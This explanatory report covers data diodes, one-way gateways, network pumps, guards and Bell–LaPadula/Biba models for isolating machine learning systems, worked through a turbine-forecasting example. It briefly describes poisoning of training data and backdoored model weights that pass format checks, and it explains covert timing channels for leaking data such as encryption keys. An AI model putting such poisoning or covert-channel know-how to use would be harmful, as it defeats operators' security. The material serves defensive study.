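# Network isolation and one-way data transfer for securing machine learning systems

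## What are air gaps and one-way links, and what do they protect?

Network isolation means limiting which other computers can exchange data with a protected system. Its strictest form is the air gap, in which the system has no connection to any other network. A less strict form is the data diode, a hardware link that can physically carry data in only one direction. Military and intelligence agencies use these measures to keep classified networks apart from the internet, and power plant operators use them to keep outsiders away from machinery. Machine learning systems are harder to isolate than classified networks or power plants. A machine learning model gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, so it usually has to keep taking in data, software and new versions of itself, any of which can carry an attack.

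### Firewalls, air gaps and data diodes

Most organisations separate their networks with a firewall, a device or program that lets traffic pass between two networks only if a list of rules allows it. Administrators can change the rules when the business needs a new connection. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes firewalls as very flexible and as the usual primary protection for industrial equipment.

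Scott (2015), in *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, calls a firewall's software rule set both its greatest strength and its greatest weakness. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the firewall's software can rewrite its rules, as Story and den Besten (2026) point out in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*. Keeping the firewall up to date helps only against flaws that its maker has already fixed. Attackers have tended to save unfixed flaws, called zero-days, for high-value targets because they are scarce and expensive to find. Story and den Besten expect lower-value targets to become less safe from zero-days because AI is speeding up the discovery of such flaws.

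A firewall rule that allows only outbound connections is also weaker than it sounds, because most network protocols send data both ways. The receiver of a file, for example, sends back acknowledgements and requests for missing pieces. The firewall has to let those replies in, and an attacker who controls the receiving computer can choose what they contain.

In the usual technical definition of an air gap, which Josefowitz (2022) discusses in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to an industry mailing list, two systems have no physical connection and data crosses between them only by hand. The discussion included a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly", which is sensible because a computer with no network cable may still have a working radio. Few systems can do without any exchange of data, so someone ends up carrying files across on a USB drive, which Story and den Besten consider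 cumbersome and insecure.

A data diode keeps a connection but makes it one-way. In the common design, light travels along an optical fibre from a transmitter on one side to a receiver on the other, and no fibre runs back. *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes* (Jones and Bowersox, 2006) specifies that the link has no return channel, even for acknowledgements. An attacker who has taken over every computer on both sides still cannot send data backwards through the diode, because reversing the link requires physical access to the equipment.

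Ordinary applications need replies, so they cannot use a data diode on its own. A one-way gateway is a data diode plus software on each side that lets these applications work across it. According to NIST's glossary entry *unidirectional gateway*, the software copies databases across the link and imitates the servers that applications normally communicate with. For example, office staff might query a copy of a plant's database on their own network without their queries reaching the original. NIST's entry *Data Diode* gives "unidirectional gateway" as another name for a data diode. The distinction is worth keeping because the security guarantee comes from the hardware alone, so a flaw in the gateway's software can lose or corrupt data in transit but cannot reverse the flow.

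### Two directions, two purposes

Security engineers commonly divide what they protect into three properties. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, gives NIST's definitions of them. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means nobody can improperly alter or destroy it. Availability means the people who need the information or the system can get to it in time. For a computer that runs machinery, integrity covers its settings and commands as well as its records.

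Whether a data diode protects confidentiality or integrity depends on its direction. In the older use, the diode points into a classified network. Analysts there can receive documents, data and software from outside, but nothing can leave through the diode, so it protects confidentiality. *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, an article from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, compares this arrangement to a one-way mirror, through which the people inside can see out and nobody can see in. The network's integrity gets no comparable protection, because a malicious file can enter along with the useful ones. Stevens (1999), in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, suggests adding virus checkers on the receiving side, but concedes that they give much less assurance than the hardware does. Malicious software that gets in still cannot send its findings back through the diode.

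The other use of a diode is to send data out of operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, while letting nothing in. Outsiders often have good reason to want data from such a system but not to send it any. Stevens describes two networks with the same secrecy level, one under stricter control than the other. Over an ordinary connection, the stricter network would be only as secure as the laxer one. With a diode pointing out of the stricter network, the laxer network's users and administrators cannot alter the stricter network's data, change its configuration or put it out of action. Stevens writes that a firewall could do a similar job, but with weaker protection. NIST also lists the one-way gateway as an alternative to a firewall. Placed between a plant's local control systems and the site-wide systems above them, the gateway may shield the controllers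 and field devices from an incident anywhere higher up.

Election officials, for example, have to publish results on the internet while protecting the database that the results come from. Jones and Bowersox note that officials had been doing this by carrying the data across by hand, or by more unusual methods. An outward diode lets officials send the results out while blocking any data from coming in.

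An outward diode does not protect the confidentiality of the data it sends. In a worked example that NIST reproduces, the managers of a power plant find that disclosure of their sensor data would do no harm, while loss of its integrity or availability could do great harm. An outward diode suits such data well. But CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, is more cautious about these measurements. Temperatures, pressures and flow rates can reveal what a plant is doing, and a model trained on them may retain traces of them long after the readings are no longer useful.

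The same link can serve either purpose, so direction is relative to the system being protected. Inbound means towards that system, and outbound means away from it. A diode from a plant to an outside computer is outbound if the plant is being protected, and inbound if the outside computer is.

### From defence networks to power plants

Defence researchers developed the idea of one-way links. Stevens, who worked for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, cites a 1988 paper on what it called a "digital diode". The US Naval Research Laboratory worked on a similar device, the data pump, which has a large channel into the secret network and a small one out of it for acknowledgements. A data diode is the limiting case, in which the outward channel has no capacity. Stevens preferred the diode partly because an inspector can confirm by looking at the cabling that nothing can flow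 backwards, whereas a data pump would be significantly harder to evaluate.

Curt Nilsen developed a similar device at Sandia while working on ways to monitor materials for arms control. He wanted to supply the same unclassified information to people on classified and unclassified computers, so he used a light-emitting diode to send it and a photodetector to receive it. Data could not go the other way, Nilsen said, "unless your photodetector turns itself into a light bulb". Owl Computing Technologies obtained rights to the design in 1998 and built products on it. Jones and Bowersox observe that the claims in Nilsen's patent cover only transmission from less secret systems to more secret ones, which reflects the device's original purpose.

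Industry took up the outward use later. In *Unidirectional Security Gateways* (2013), Ginter reports that one-way gateways had emerged as an alternative to firewalls over the previous five years or so, and that they were extensively deployed at nuclear and conventional power stations. Ginter worked for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells the gateways, so the report may overstate their use. Thirteen years later, Story and den Besten still find data diodes mostly in nuclear plants and in government networks that handle classified information, which they attribute partly to cost.

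### How data moves through a learning system

The model is one part of a machine learning system. The system takes in raw data, such as sensor readings or maintenance records. Software called a feature pipeline turns this data into numerical inputs, called features, such as an hourly average or a rate of change. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with known outcomes and adjusts the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to reduce the errors. The finished version goes into a model registry, the store from which engineers deploy approved versions. Serving means running a deployed version on new features to produce predictions. The system also sends out logs, measurements and usage reports, together called telemetry, often to a vendor.

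The table below takes the learning system as the one under protection and lists what each stage may exchange with the outside.

| Stage | Inbound | Outbound |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Sensor readings, maintenance records | Usually nothing |
| Feature pipeline | Pipeline code, reference data such as sensor calibrations | Usually nothing |
| Training | Software libraries, sometimes a model that others have already trained | Usually nothing |
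| Model registry | New model versions from a vendor or another team | Approved versions for use at other sites |
| Serving | Fresh data on which to make predictions | Predictions |
| Telemetry | Fixes, settings or updates that a vendor sends in response | Logs, measurements, usage reports |

Most of the entries are inbound, which distinguishes a learning system from the systems that engineers designed data diodes for. A turbine controller can run for a long time without outside data. A model can also run without new data, but its predictions tend to get worse as the equipment ages or the operators change how they run it. This decline is called model drift, and CISA advises operators to keep refining their models with new plant data. Cutting off inbound data therefore makes a learning system less useful, which is less often true of a control system.

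Each stage also feeds the next, with features going into training and the resulting weights going through the registry into serving. An attacker who can alter the raw data may not need to break into any later stage, because normal operation will carry the effects forward.

### A turbine model in the cloud

CISA's guidance includes a fictional assessment of AI for maintaining an industrial generator. The operator wants 30 days' warning of failures and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The system needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and must process large amounts of plant data in near real time.

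Suppose a power plant builds a similar system for its turbines. Sensors measure vibration, bearing temperature and speed, and a historian, which is a database inside the plant's control network, collects the readings. Software next to the historian sends a copy of each reading through a data diode to a computer on the plant's business network. That computer forwards the readings to a cloud, meaning computers that a provider rents out over the internet. There, a feature pipeline turns the readings into features, and a model uses them to estimate the chance that each turbine will fail within the next month. The forecasts go to a maintenance planner on the business network, who decides whether to schedule a repair. The readings also go into storage, and engineers retrain the model on them from time to time.

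This arrangement closely follows CISA's advice. The agencies recommend pushing necessary data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network, and using one-way transfer where data must cross into business networks. They aim to keep the AI system from becoming a persistent attack path, a route by which an attacker's data or commands can reach the plant.

An attacker who takes over the entire cloud account and the computer on the business network can read every measurement the plant has sent and falsify every forecast, but cannot use the diode to send a command to a turbine. A false forecast might still lead the planner to replace a good part or ignore a failing one. But the planner is a person who can inspect the part before ordering a new one, so this gives the attacker a much more limited way to affect the plant than a network connection to the controllers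 would.

The model, by contrast, is in the cloud on the receiving side of the diode, which carries false readings as readily as true ones. An attacker who has tampered with a sensor or the historian can feed the model any values they choose. If those values enter the training data, they can change how the model behaves from then on. Altering training data for this purpose is called poisoning, and CISA names it among the risks to plant data. An attacker on the business network can do the same by changing the readings after they have passed through the diode. Model updates, software libraries and the cloud provider's management connections reach the model without passing through the diode.

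So the diode protects the plant from the cloud, but it doesn't protect the model from the data it receives. In one respect it makes the model harder to defend, because the software in the cloud can't query a sensor again when a reading looks wrong. Someone has to telephone the control room instead.

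## How does a one-way link carry data without replies?

Story and den Besten built a working diode like the one in the turbine example from two media converters, a fibre splitter and some electrical tape, which together cost about $70 in 2025. Getting data across it intact took more work, because most network software relies on replies.

### Building the link

A media converter is a small box that turns the electrical signals on a network cable into light on an optical fibre, and light back into electrical signals. It has one port that transmits light and one that receives it. An ordinary connection between two converters uses a fibre in each direction. A diode uses only the fibre from the sender's transmit port to the receiver's receive port.

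The link does not work with that single fibre alone, because Ethernet equipment begins with autonegotiation, in which the two ends exchange signals to agree on how to communicate. The sending converter receives no light, so it cannot complete this step, and no data moves. Story and den Besten therefore added the splitter, which sends part of the sender's light to the receiver and the rest back into the sender's own receive port. The converter detects a signal there and the link comes up. This loop carries nothing from the receiving side. They also taped over the receiver's transmit port, where the return fibre would normally go.

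### Sending without replies

Most applications move data with the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which sends data only after the two machines have exchanged a request, a reply and a confirmation. The reply cannot travel back across a diode, so the connection never opens. Software for diodes instead uses the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which sends each packet independently and does not wait for a reply.

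A one-way link also prevents the sender from looking up the receiver's address. To send a packet to another machine on its local network, a computer needs that machine's hardware address. It normally uses the Address Resolution Protocol, which broadcasts a query and waits for a reply. No reply can come back through a diode, so an administrator has to enter the address by hand. Some programs avoid this by addressing their packets to every machine on the link, which works well enough when there is only one receiver.

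UDP also has no way to recover a lost packet. A TCP sender retransmits data that the receiver doesn't acknowledge. A sender behind a diode gets no acknowledgements, so it has to include redundant data from the start. The simplest method is to send everything twice. Forward error correction protects against loss with less traffic by adding repair packets that the sender computes from the data. For example, a repair packet for two packets, A and B, can record whether their bits differ at each position. Any two of the three packets are then enough to reconstruct the third. Practical codes apply the same idea to blocks of many packets.

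### Where packets go missing

Story and den Besten connected two small Linux computers through their diode and measured how often transfers arrived intact. In each trial, they sent 1 gigabit (Gbit), or 125 megabytes, of random data and compared SHA-256 digests of the data sent and the data received. A digest is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. They ran 10,000 trials for each configuration. They tested three existing open-source programs: netcat, a general networking tool; UDPcast; and lidi, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. They also tested two programs they had written themselves, a bare test program and a fuller one called pydiode.

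The fibre was very reliable. In the tests of the bare program on Linux, 99.99% of the packet loss happened because the receiving program collected packets too slowly. The operating system keeps arriving packets in a buffer until the program reads them. On Linux the buffer holds 213 kilobytes by default, which a gigabit link can fill in less than two milliseconds. If the buffer fills while the program is writing earlier data, the system discards new packets. The remaining losses, about one packet in 50 million, came from somewhere lower in the system.

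Changes to the receiving computer therefore help more than a better cable would. A program can read packets and write them out in separate threads, which run alongside each other, so that writing never holds up reading. Larger packets help on Linux because the program has fewer of them to handle. At full speed, raising the data in each packet from 1,472 to 65,507 bytes raised the bare program's success rate from 9.85% to 99.95%. Enlarging the buffer to 8.4 megabytes did about as well even with small packets, but on Linux that requires administrator rights.

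Slowing the sender down is common advice, and it generally helped when separate threads handled reading and writing. When a single thread did both, it made things much worse. Only 32.62% of transfers succeeded at 500 megabits per second, compared with 75.29% at 750 and 99.61% with no limit. Story and den Besten do not give a cause, but power saving could explain it. A lightly loaded processor may lower its speed, so each write takes longer and blocks reading for longer. This would matter much less with a separate thread for writing. Their measurements do not test this explanation. In response to the problem, they made pydiode transmit at a steady rate, repeating or padding the data whenever its input slows down.

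The table shows a selection of Story and den Besten's results on Linux.

| Program | Protection against loss | Transfers intact | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast | None | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast | 32 repair packets per 128 data packets, limited to 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 2% repair data (the default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
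| pydiode | Each chunk sent once | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode | Each chunk sent twice | 100% | 2.35 s |

Lidi needed 50% repair data even though few packets went missing overall. Losses come in bursts, because an overflowing buffer discards several packets in a row. Most of a burst probably falls within one block of data, and a small number of repair packets for that block cannot make up the loss. For the same reason, a copy of a packet is little use if it is sent right after the original. Pydiode sends a whole chunk of 100 packets before repeating it, so it can survive the loss of up to 100 packets in a row. That margin is fairly small, since the bare program lost 109 packets close together in one trial.

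How a program fails also matters if it runs unattended. When a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program never exited, and the test script had to stop it after 60 seconds. One UDPcast receiver hung for hours. pydiode ends each transfer with a digest of all the data, so the receiving program can report an error.

The receiving program should also get a security review if the diode points into the protected network, because an attacker's packets would reach it first. Here pydiode has the advantage of being short, at 1,887 lines of Python compared with UDPcast's 7,709 lines of C. The lidi program has 3,592 lines of Rust, but it also depends on 887,355 lines of other people's code.

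These results come from one model of Linux computer and, for the paper's own two programs, one model of Mac. They cannot be compared with commercial diodes, because the makers of those diodes do not publish reliability figures.

### Sending a large model

The trials moved 125 megabytes at a time, and model files can be far larger. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Lidi needed 1.61 seconds per gigabit with 50% repair data, so sending the model at that rate would take about 30 minutes.

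The default setting would be quicker, at about 21 minutes, but the file would almost never arrive intact. If each gigabit has a 99.29% chance of getting through and failures are independent, the chance that all 1,120 get through is 0.9929 to the power of 1,120, or about 0.03%. Failures may instead cluster, for instance when the receiving computer is busy for a while, which would make an intact transfer more likely, but the default setting would still be a poor way to deliver a model.

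Even settings that had no failures in 10,000 trials may have a nonzero failure rate. A program that failed 0.03% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 trials without a failure, so 0.03% is the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 1,120 Gbit is about 28.5%.

A better method is to cut the file into 1,120 pieces, give each a checksum (a digest used to detect damage), and send the whole set repeatedly on a schedule. The receiver keeps every piece that arrives intact and fills the gaps from later passes. With lidi's default setting, a second pass raises the chance of a complete file from 0.03% to about 94.5%, and a third raises it to 99.96%. All three passes take a little over an hour. With 50% repair data, two passes take about an hour and leave roughly a 0.01% chance of a gap, even at the pessimistic failure rate.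 Most of the resent data is redundant because the sender cannot resend only the missing pieces unless someone tells its operator which ones they are.

Splitting the file also limits the damage from a crash. When Story and den Besten repeatedly sent streams of 1,000 Gbit, close to the size of this model, between Mac minis, the computers crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours. A checksum only detects accidental errors, because an attacker who changes a piece can compute a matching checksum for it. A model update therefore also needs a digital signature.

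### Proxies and copied databases

A diode can carry live data as well as files, with a proxy on each side to communicate with the applications. Story and den Besten give an example for MQTT, a protocol in which sensors publish readings to a central server called a broker and other programs subscribe to them. Their relay subscribes to everything on the plant's broker and writes each message as a line of text. The lines cross the diode, and a second relay publishes them to a broker on the business network. In the turbine example, the forwarding computer could then subscribe to the readings as though the sensors were on its own network.

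The same approach works for applications that require TCP. *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols* (Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues) describes a gateway made of two computers with a one-way optical link between them. The computer on the sending side accepts the TCP connection, acknowledges the data itself and forwards it over UDP. The other computer buffers the data and delivers it over a new TCP connection. The acknowledgement therefore confirms only that the gateway has the data. If the receiving computer's buffer is full or the destination is switched off, the data is lost even though the sender has received an acknowledgement.

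A copied database can also miss an update that is lost in transit. The copy on the business network then stays wrong until it is corrected, and users may not notice. Numbering the updates lets the software detect a gap, and sending a complete copy every night repairs it. Users can also see only the data the plant chooses to send, so an engineer who wants vibration readings at ten times the usual detail has to ask somebody at the plant to change what it exports.

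### Letting acknowledgements back

The US Naval Research Laboratory's pump restores reliable delivery by letting only acknowledgements out of the secret network. Kang and Moskowitz (1993) proposed it in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* because they considered sending without acknowledgements too unreliable and ordinary acknowledgements too easy to misuse.

The pump sits between an open network and a secret one and contains a buffer. It stores each message from the open side and sends back an acknowledgement. It then passes the message to the secret side, waits for an acknowledgement, and deletes its copy. If the buffer is on storage that survives a power cut, a crash loses nothing, because at least one side of each transfer always has the message. The pump generates the acknowledgements that go to the open side, so nobody on the secret side can hide text in them.

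The timing of acknowledgements can still carry information. Suppose an attacker has malicious software on both sides. The software on the secret side stops accepting messages until the buffer is full. The pump then can't store or acknowledge a new message until the secret side takes an old one out, so the software there controls when the open side gets each acknowledgement. A short delay can stand for 0 and a long one for 1. This is a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it.

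Kang and Moskowitz calculated how much an attacker could send this way. Let the short delay last *d* and the long one 2*d*. Every sequence of signals that fills a time *t* ends in either a short delay or a long one, so the number of possible sequences is

N(t) = N(t − d) + N(t − 2d).

The Fibonacci numbers follow the same rule and grow in the long run by a factor of about 1.618 at each step, so the channel carries log₂(1.618), or about 0.69 bits, in each interval *d*. Using more than two lengths of delay raises the limit towards 1 bit per interval, or 1,000 bits per second if the shortest delay is a millisecond.

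As a defence, the pump slows its own acknowledgements until their average delay matches the secret side's recent average. The open side then sends no faster than the secret side can receive, so the buffer is hard to fill. One unusually slow reply barely changes the average. The pump also adds a random delay to each acknowledgement, with no fixed maximum, because any delay beyond a maximum would be an unmistakable signal. Kang and Moskowitz estimate that a buffer of *n* messages cuts the leak to at most 1/*n* of its earlier limit, so a 100-message buffer would reduce a limit of 1,000 bits per second to 10. When there is no attacker, the defence barely slows the transfer, since the open side would have to wait for the secret side anyway.

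Ogurtsov and colleagues built both the pump and a plain store-and-forward gateway without its defences. From their measurements, they estimated that the plain gateway leaked about 33 bits per second on computers with 66 MHz processors. The pump was 10% to 12% slower than the plain gateway while an attacker was signalling, which they considered acceptable. They questioned Kang and Moskowitz's upper limit on the pump's leak because it rested on three attack strategies, and another strategy or a combination might leak more. The objection is fair, because the moving average is information from the secret side and affects every acknowledgement the pump sends.

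Their alternative, the Quantized Pump, limits the leak regardless of the attacker's strategy. Every *T* seconds, the half of the device that faces the secret side passes exactly one bit to the other half, which then speeds up or slows down by a fixed step. The leak cannot exceed 1/*T* bits per second, as long as the two halves do not affect each other in some other way, such as by sharing a processor. This design needs a larger buffer because the open side may keep sending after the secret side has stopped accepting messages. In their example, a link of 100 kilobytes per second with a leak of at most one bit every 10 seconds needs a buffer of 5.5 megabytes.

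The harm from a leak of this size depends on what the attacker wants to steal. At 33 bits per second, stealing the 140-gigabyte model would take about a thousand years, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take 8 seconds. Even at one bit every 10 seconds, stealing the key would take only 43 minutes.

Ogurtsov and colleagues also describe a stricter device, which David Goldschlag proposed for use beside a one-way optical link. It waits a fixed period before confirming delivery, even if the secret side acknowledges it sooner. If no acknowledgement arrives in that time, the device shuts down the link until someone resets it by hand. An attacker could signal by withholding an acknowledgement, but that would stop all traffic.

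The pump was built, but Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck (2005), in *The Pump*, report difficulties with manufacturing and certification. Seventeen years after the pump was first proposed, researchers were still studying its leak. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2010), in *Directed information and the NRL network pump*, present what they call the first model of the pump as a communication system with feedback, but it covers only certain situations.

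### Guards

Unlike a diode or a pump, a guard controls what the data contains. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists guards, data diodes and content filters among the common parts of a cross domain solution, the usual name for a system that moves data between networks with different levels of secrecy or trust.

A guard typically ends the sender's connection, extracts the content and checks it against a set of rules. If the content passes, the guard opens a new connection on the other side and sends the content on. A malformed packet that exploits a flaw in network software therefore stops at the guard. Nexor's *The silent workhorse of cross domain assurance* describes GuarDiode, a commercial product that breaks and rebuilds connections this way. The uses it lists include exporting security logs from classified networks to monitoring systems on less trusted ones.

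Some guards rebuild the content too. For the turbine readings, a guard could check that each line has a sensor name on its list and a number within a plausible range, then write the accepted values into a new file. A malicious program hidden in the original file would not be in the new one. Rebuilding is practical for data with a simple, fixed structure, and the Australian Signals Directorate includes fixed-format messages among the uses for cross domain solutions. It is much harder for office documents, which can legitimately contain almost anything. Model weights are also hard because a guard can confirm that a file holds the right quantity of numbers in the right arrangement, but the weights of a model with a backdoor are valid numbers too.

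The guard is more complex than the diode, and an attacker may get through a flaw in its software, as with a firewall. Even without such a flaw, the guard will pass a false bearing temperature that is within the normal range.

### Paired diodes

If the power plant wanted the cloud's forecasts to reach its control network automatically, it could install a second diode pointing inward. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a vendor's brochure, shows this arrangement, with separate paths for imports and exports, each with its own one-way hardware. The import path also includes a protocol break, where the original connection ends.

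A pair of diodes has some advantages over an ordinary two-way connection. No replies travel back along the path that carries the data, and each path can have a guard with rules suited to its direction. For example, the plant could limit imports to a turbine number and a probability while allowing a wide range of measurements out.

But the plant would lose the physical guarantee it had with a single diode. Each diode still carries data only one way, but the two together form a loop, and only the guards limit what passes through it. An attacker who got past the import guard could send commands in through one diode and collect the results through the other.

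The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now discourages organisations from treating any such device as a complete solution. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes cross domain as a way to understand and reduce the risks in an organisation's data flows, rather than as a single appliance between two networks. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC recommends a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in the data as it moves from one zone to the next. The NCSC is also phasing out its older design patterns for importing and exporting data and will replace them.

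### One-way flow in verified software

A customer who rents computers from a cloud provider usually can't install a fibre diode in the provider's building. In *vCDS*, Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues propose enforcing one-way transfer in software instead, using the seL4 operating system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls what every other program on a computer can reach. Researchers have proved that seL4's code behaves as its specification says, which has been done for very few kernels. Daughety and colleagues believe theirs is the first cross domain design built on a kernel with such a proof.

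Daughety and colleagues' design runs two virtual machines, which are simulated computers, on one physical computer, with one handling open data and the other secret data. The open machine passes data to the secret one through shared memory configured to carry data in one direction only. They call this a data diode, although it has no physical barrier to reverse flow. Any data that has to come back goes through a separate one-way channel with a guard, which checks that the data has not been altered and filters it by properties such as network address. They built a version for a network sensor that uses secret detection rules to examine traffic on an open network without revealing the rules.

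The system needs no special cabling, and its loss of speed is modest. It moved 327 megabytes per second from the open side to the secret side, 19% less than an ordinary Linux program using shared memory. When the secret side also processed the data, the loss was 30%.

The proof has important gaps, which Daughety and colleagues acknowledge. It does not cover timing, so an attacker might open a covert channel similar to the pump's. It assumes that the hardware behaves correctly. The one-way memory also depends on the system being configured properly, which the developers knew of no way to prove. The proof also does not cover the AMD processor feature that encrypts the secret machine's memory, which the design needs for protection when it runs on somebody else's computer.

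## What does isolation guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Two sets of rules from the 1970s explain why a data diode's direction determines what it protects. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote one for secrecy, and Kenneth Biba wrote the other for integrity. MITRE, a US research organisation, produced both for the Air Force.

### The Bell–LaPadula rules

The Bell–LaPadula rules give each running program p a secrecy level L(p), such as Unclassified or Secret, and each file f a secrecy level L(f).

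- No reading up: the program may read the file only if L(p) ≥ L(f).
- No writing down: the program may write to the file only if L(p) ≤ L(f).

An Unclassified program should not open a Secret file, and a Secret program should not write to an Unclassified one. The reason for the second rule is less obvious, and Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains it with an example. Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick opens the file in a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor secretly makes a copy that Harry can read. If Tom and Dick work at the Secret level and Harry at Unclassified, the ban on writing down blocks the copy. If Harry also works at the Secret level, the rules don't block it, because they only control movement between levels.

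Bell's *Secure Computer Systems* (1974) gives the general argument. A program that can read a Secret file and write to an Unclassified one might copy secrets into the Unclassified file. That file's label would not show that it held secrets, so the system could no longer control who sees them. The earlier version of the model treated every program as capable of this, but Bell exempted programs shown not to mix levels. Sandhu notes that people are exempt too. Someone with Secret clearance is allowed to write an Unclassified document, because the rules assume that cleared people do not leak.

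The rules cover only files and other things meant for storing or sharing data, so they don't cover covert channels. For example, a Secret program could signal to an Unclassified one by taking up most of the computer's memory. The Unclassified program would detect this when its request for memory failed. Sandhu reports that such channels could carry several million bits per second if nobody had tried to limit them.

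### The Biba rules

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) contains Biba's rules. Under its definitions, a system has integrity if it keeps behaving as its creators intended, and sabotage is any improper change to it. Each program and file gets an integrity level, and the inequalities that govern access are the reverse of those for secrecy.

- No reading down: the program may read the file only if I(p) ≤ I(f).
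- No writing up: the program may write to the file only if I(p) ≥ I(f).

The ban on writing up prevents direct sabotage, such as an untrusted program overwriting a trusted one. The ban on reading down prevents indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program does harm because somebody has given it bad data or code. MITRE compares direct sabotage to an assault with a knife, and indirect sabotage to poison hidden in food.

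The proof that the rules work is short. Suppose information passes along a chain, in which program 1 reads file 1 and writes file 2, program 2 reads file 2 and writes file 3, and so on. At each step,

I(file *k*+1) ≤ I(program *k*) ≤ I(file *k*).

The integrity level can therefore never rise along the chain, so nothing from a low-integrity file can reach a higher-integrity one, however many programs handle it. The proof assumes that the assigned levels are correct.

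If applied strictly, the rules would stop a learning system from training on any data its operators trust less than the finished model. MITRE also describes two looser policies. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read. A turbine model trained on readings from the business network would count as no more trustworthy than that network. Under the "ring" policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, but it must itself check what it reads. Most learning systems work roughly this way, so their integrity depends on how good those checks are.

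### What a diode enforces

The same reasoning applies to whole networks connected by a diode. The Bell–LaPadula rules allow data to flow from network A to network B if L(B) ≥ L(A), and the Biba rules allow it if I(A) ≥ I(B).

An inbound diode from an open network to a secret one satisfies Bell–LaPadula, but it breaks Biba if the secret network needs higher integrity than the open one. An outbound diode from a power plant to a business network satisfies Biba, because the plant needs higher integrity, but it breaks Bell–LaPadula if the plant's data is secret.

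Sandhu points out that the two sets of rules are mathematically the same, since either end of a scale can be called the top. If a system uses a single label for both secrecy and integrity, both sets together forbid all flow between levels, which amounts to an air gap.

Separate labels allow more transfers. For example, a secret network could take in published calibration tables from a national standards laboratory without breaking either set of rules, provided that the laboratory is at least as trustworthy as the network. The operator of an inbound diode therefore has to judge how trustworthy the source is, which doesn't depend on the diode.

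The table shows what each arrangement does for the protected system.

| Link | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound only | Strong: secrets cannot leave through the link | None: malicious data can enter with useful data | Weak: a flood of data or a malformed file can still stop the system |
| Outbound only | None for exported data, and malware inside could export more | Strong: outsiders cannot change anything through the link | Strong against attacks over the link, but fixes cannot arrive that way |
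| No link | Strong against theft over a network, but people can carry data out | Strong against network attacks, but a USB drive can bring malware in | Strong against network attacks, but data and fixes arrive slowly |

The entries for availability do not follow from either set of rules. Sandhu calls the relationship between information flow and availability "tenuous at best".

Even strong guarantees take a lot for granted, as the security documents for one commercial diode show. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) sets out the guarantees of a diode built to meet the highest assurance level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The device contains no software, firmware or memory. Its two security objectives are to keep the receiving network's data confidential and to protect the integrity of the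 sending network. It has no objective for availability, and it passes on everything it receives "without interpreting this data".

The guarantees depend on three assumptions about the site. First, the only connections between the networks must be diodes pointing the same way. The pair of opposing diodes in some cross domain products would break this assumption. Second, the site must physically protect the diode to the stricter of the two networks' standards. Third, nobody on the receiving network can have control of the diode's power supply, because malware there could switch the diode on and off, and a computer on the sending side could read the interruptions as a message.

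### Systems that need both directions

A learning system that takes data from a network and returns answers to the same network needs information to flow both ways. Bell–LaPadula allows this only if L(system) ≥ L(network) and L(network) ≥ L(system), so the two levels must be equal. The same applies to integrity. By these rules, the system can't hold data that must be kept secret from the network, and it can't be more trustworthy than the network. A single diode can't change this, because it would block either the data or the answers.

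Isolation protects the model better if the data comes from one network and the answers go to another. In the turbine example, one diode could carry readings from the plant to the model, and another could carry forecasts from the model to the maintenance planner. Nobody on the planner's network could then tamper with the model, although someone could still do so by sending false readings from the plant. Retraining would be difficult because the model has to learn which turbines failed, and the repair records are on the planner's network, which cannot send data to the model.

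GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, states in its security manual that diodes force incoming and outgoing data onto different routes, which makes it much harder for an attacker to use one route both to break in and to take information out. The attacker has to defeat two sets of defences, but the two routes still form a loop.

When organisations need to move data in the forbidden direction, they usually make an exception. Sandhu describes a sanitising process that, unlike any other program, may read secret data and release a cleaned version. Such exceptions fall outside the lattice of levels, so the proofs do not cover them. Guards and human reviewers are exceptions of this kind. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) advises having a trustworthy person review and authorise data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. This works for an occasional report, but no reviewer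 could keep up with a model that makes thousands of predictions a minute.

### A terminal that only receives

*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes running the model where people need its answers to avoid an outbound network link. It makes the strongest recent claim for one-way links, that a distant attacker has no way into a receive-only AI terminal.

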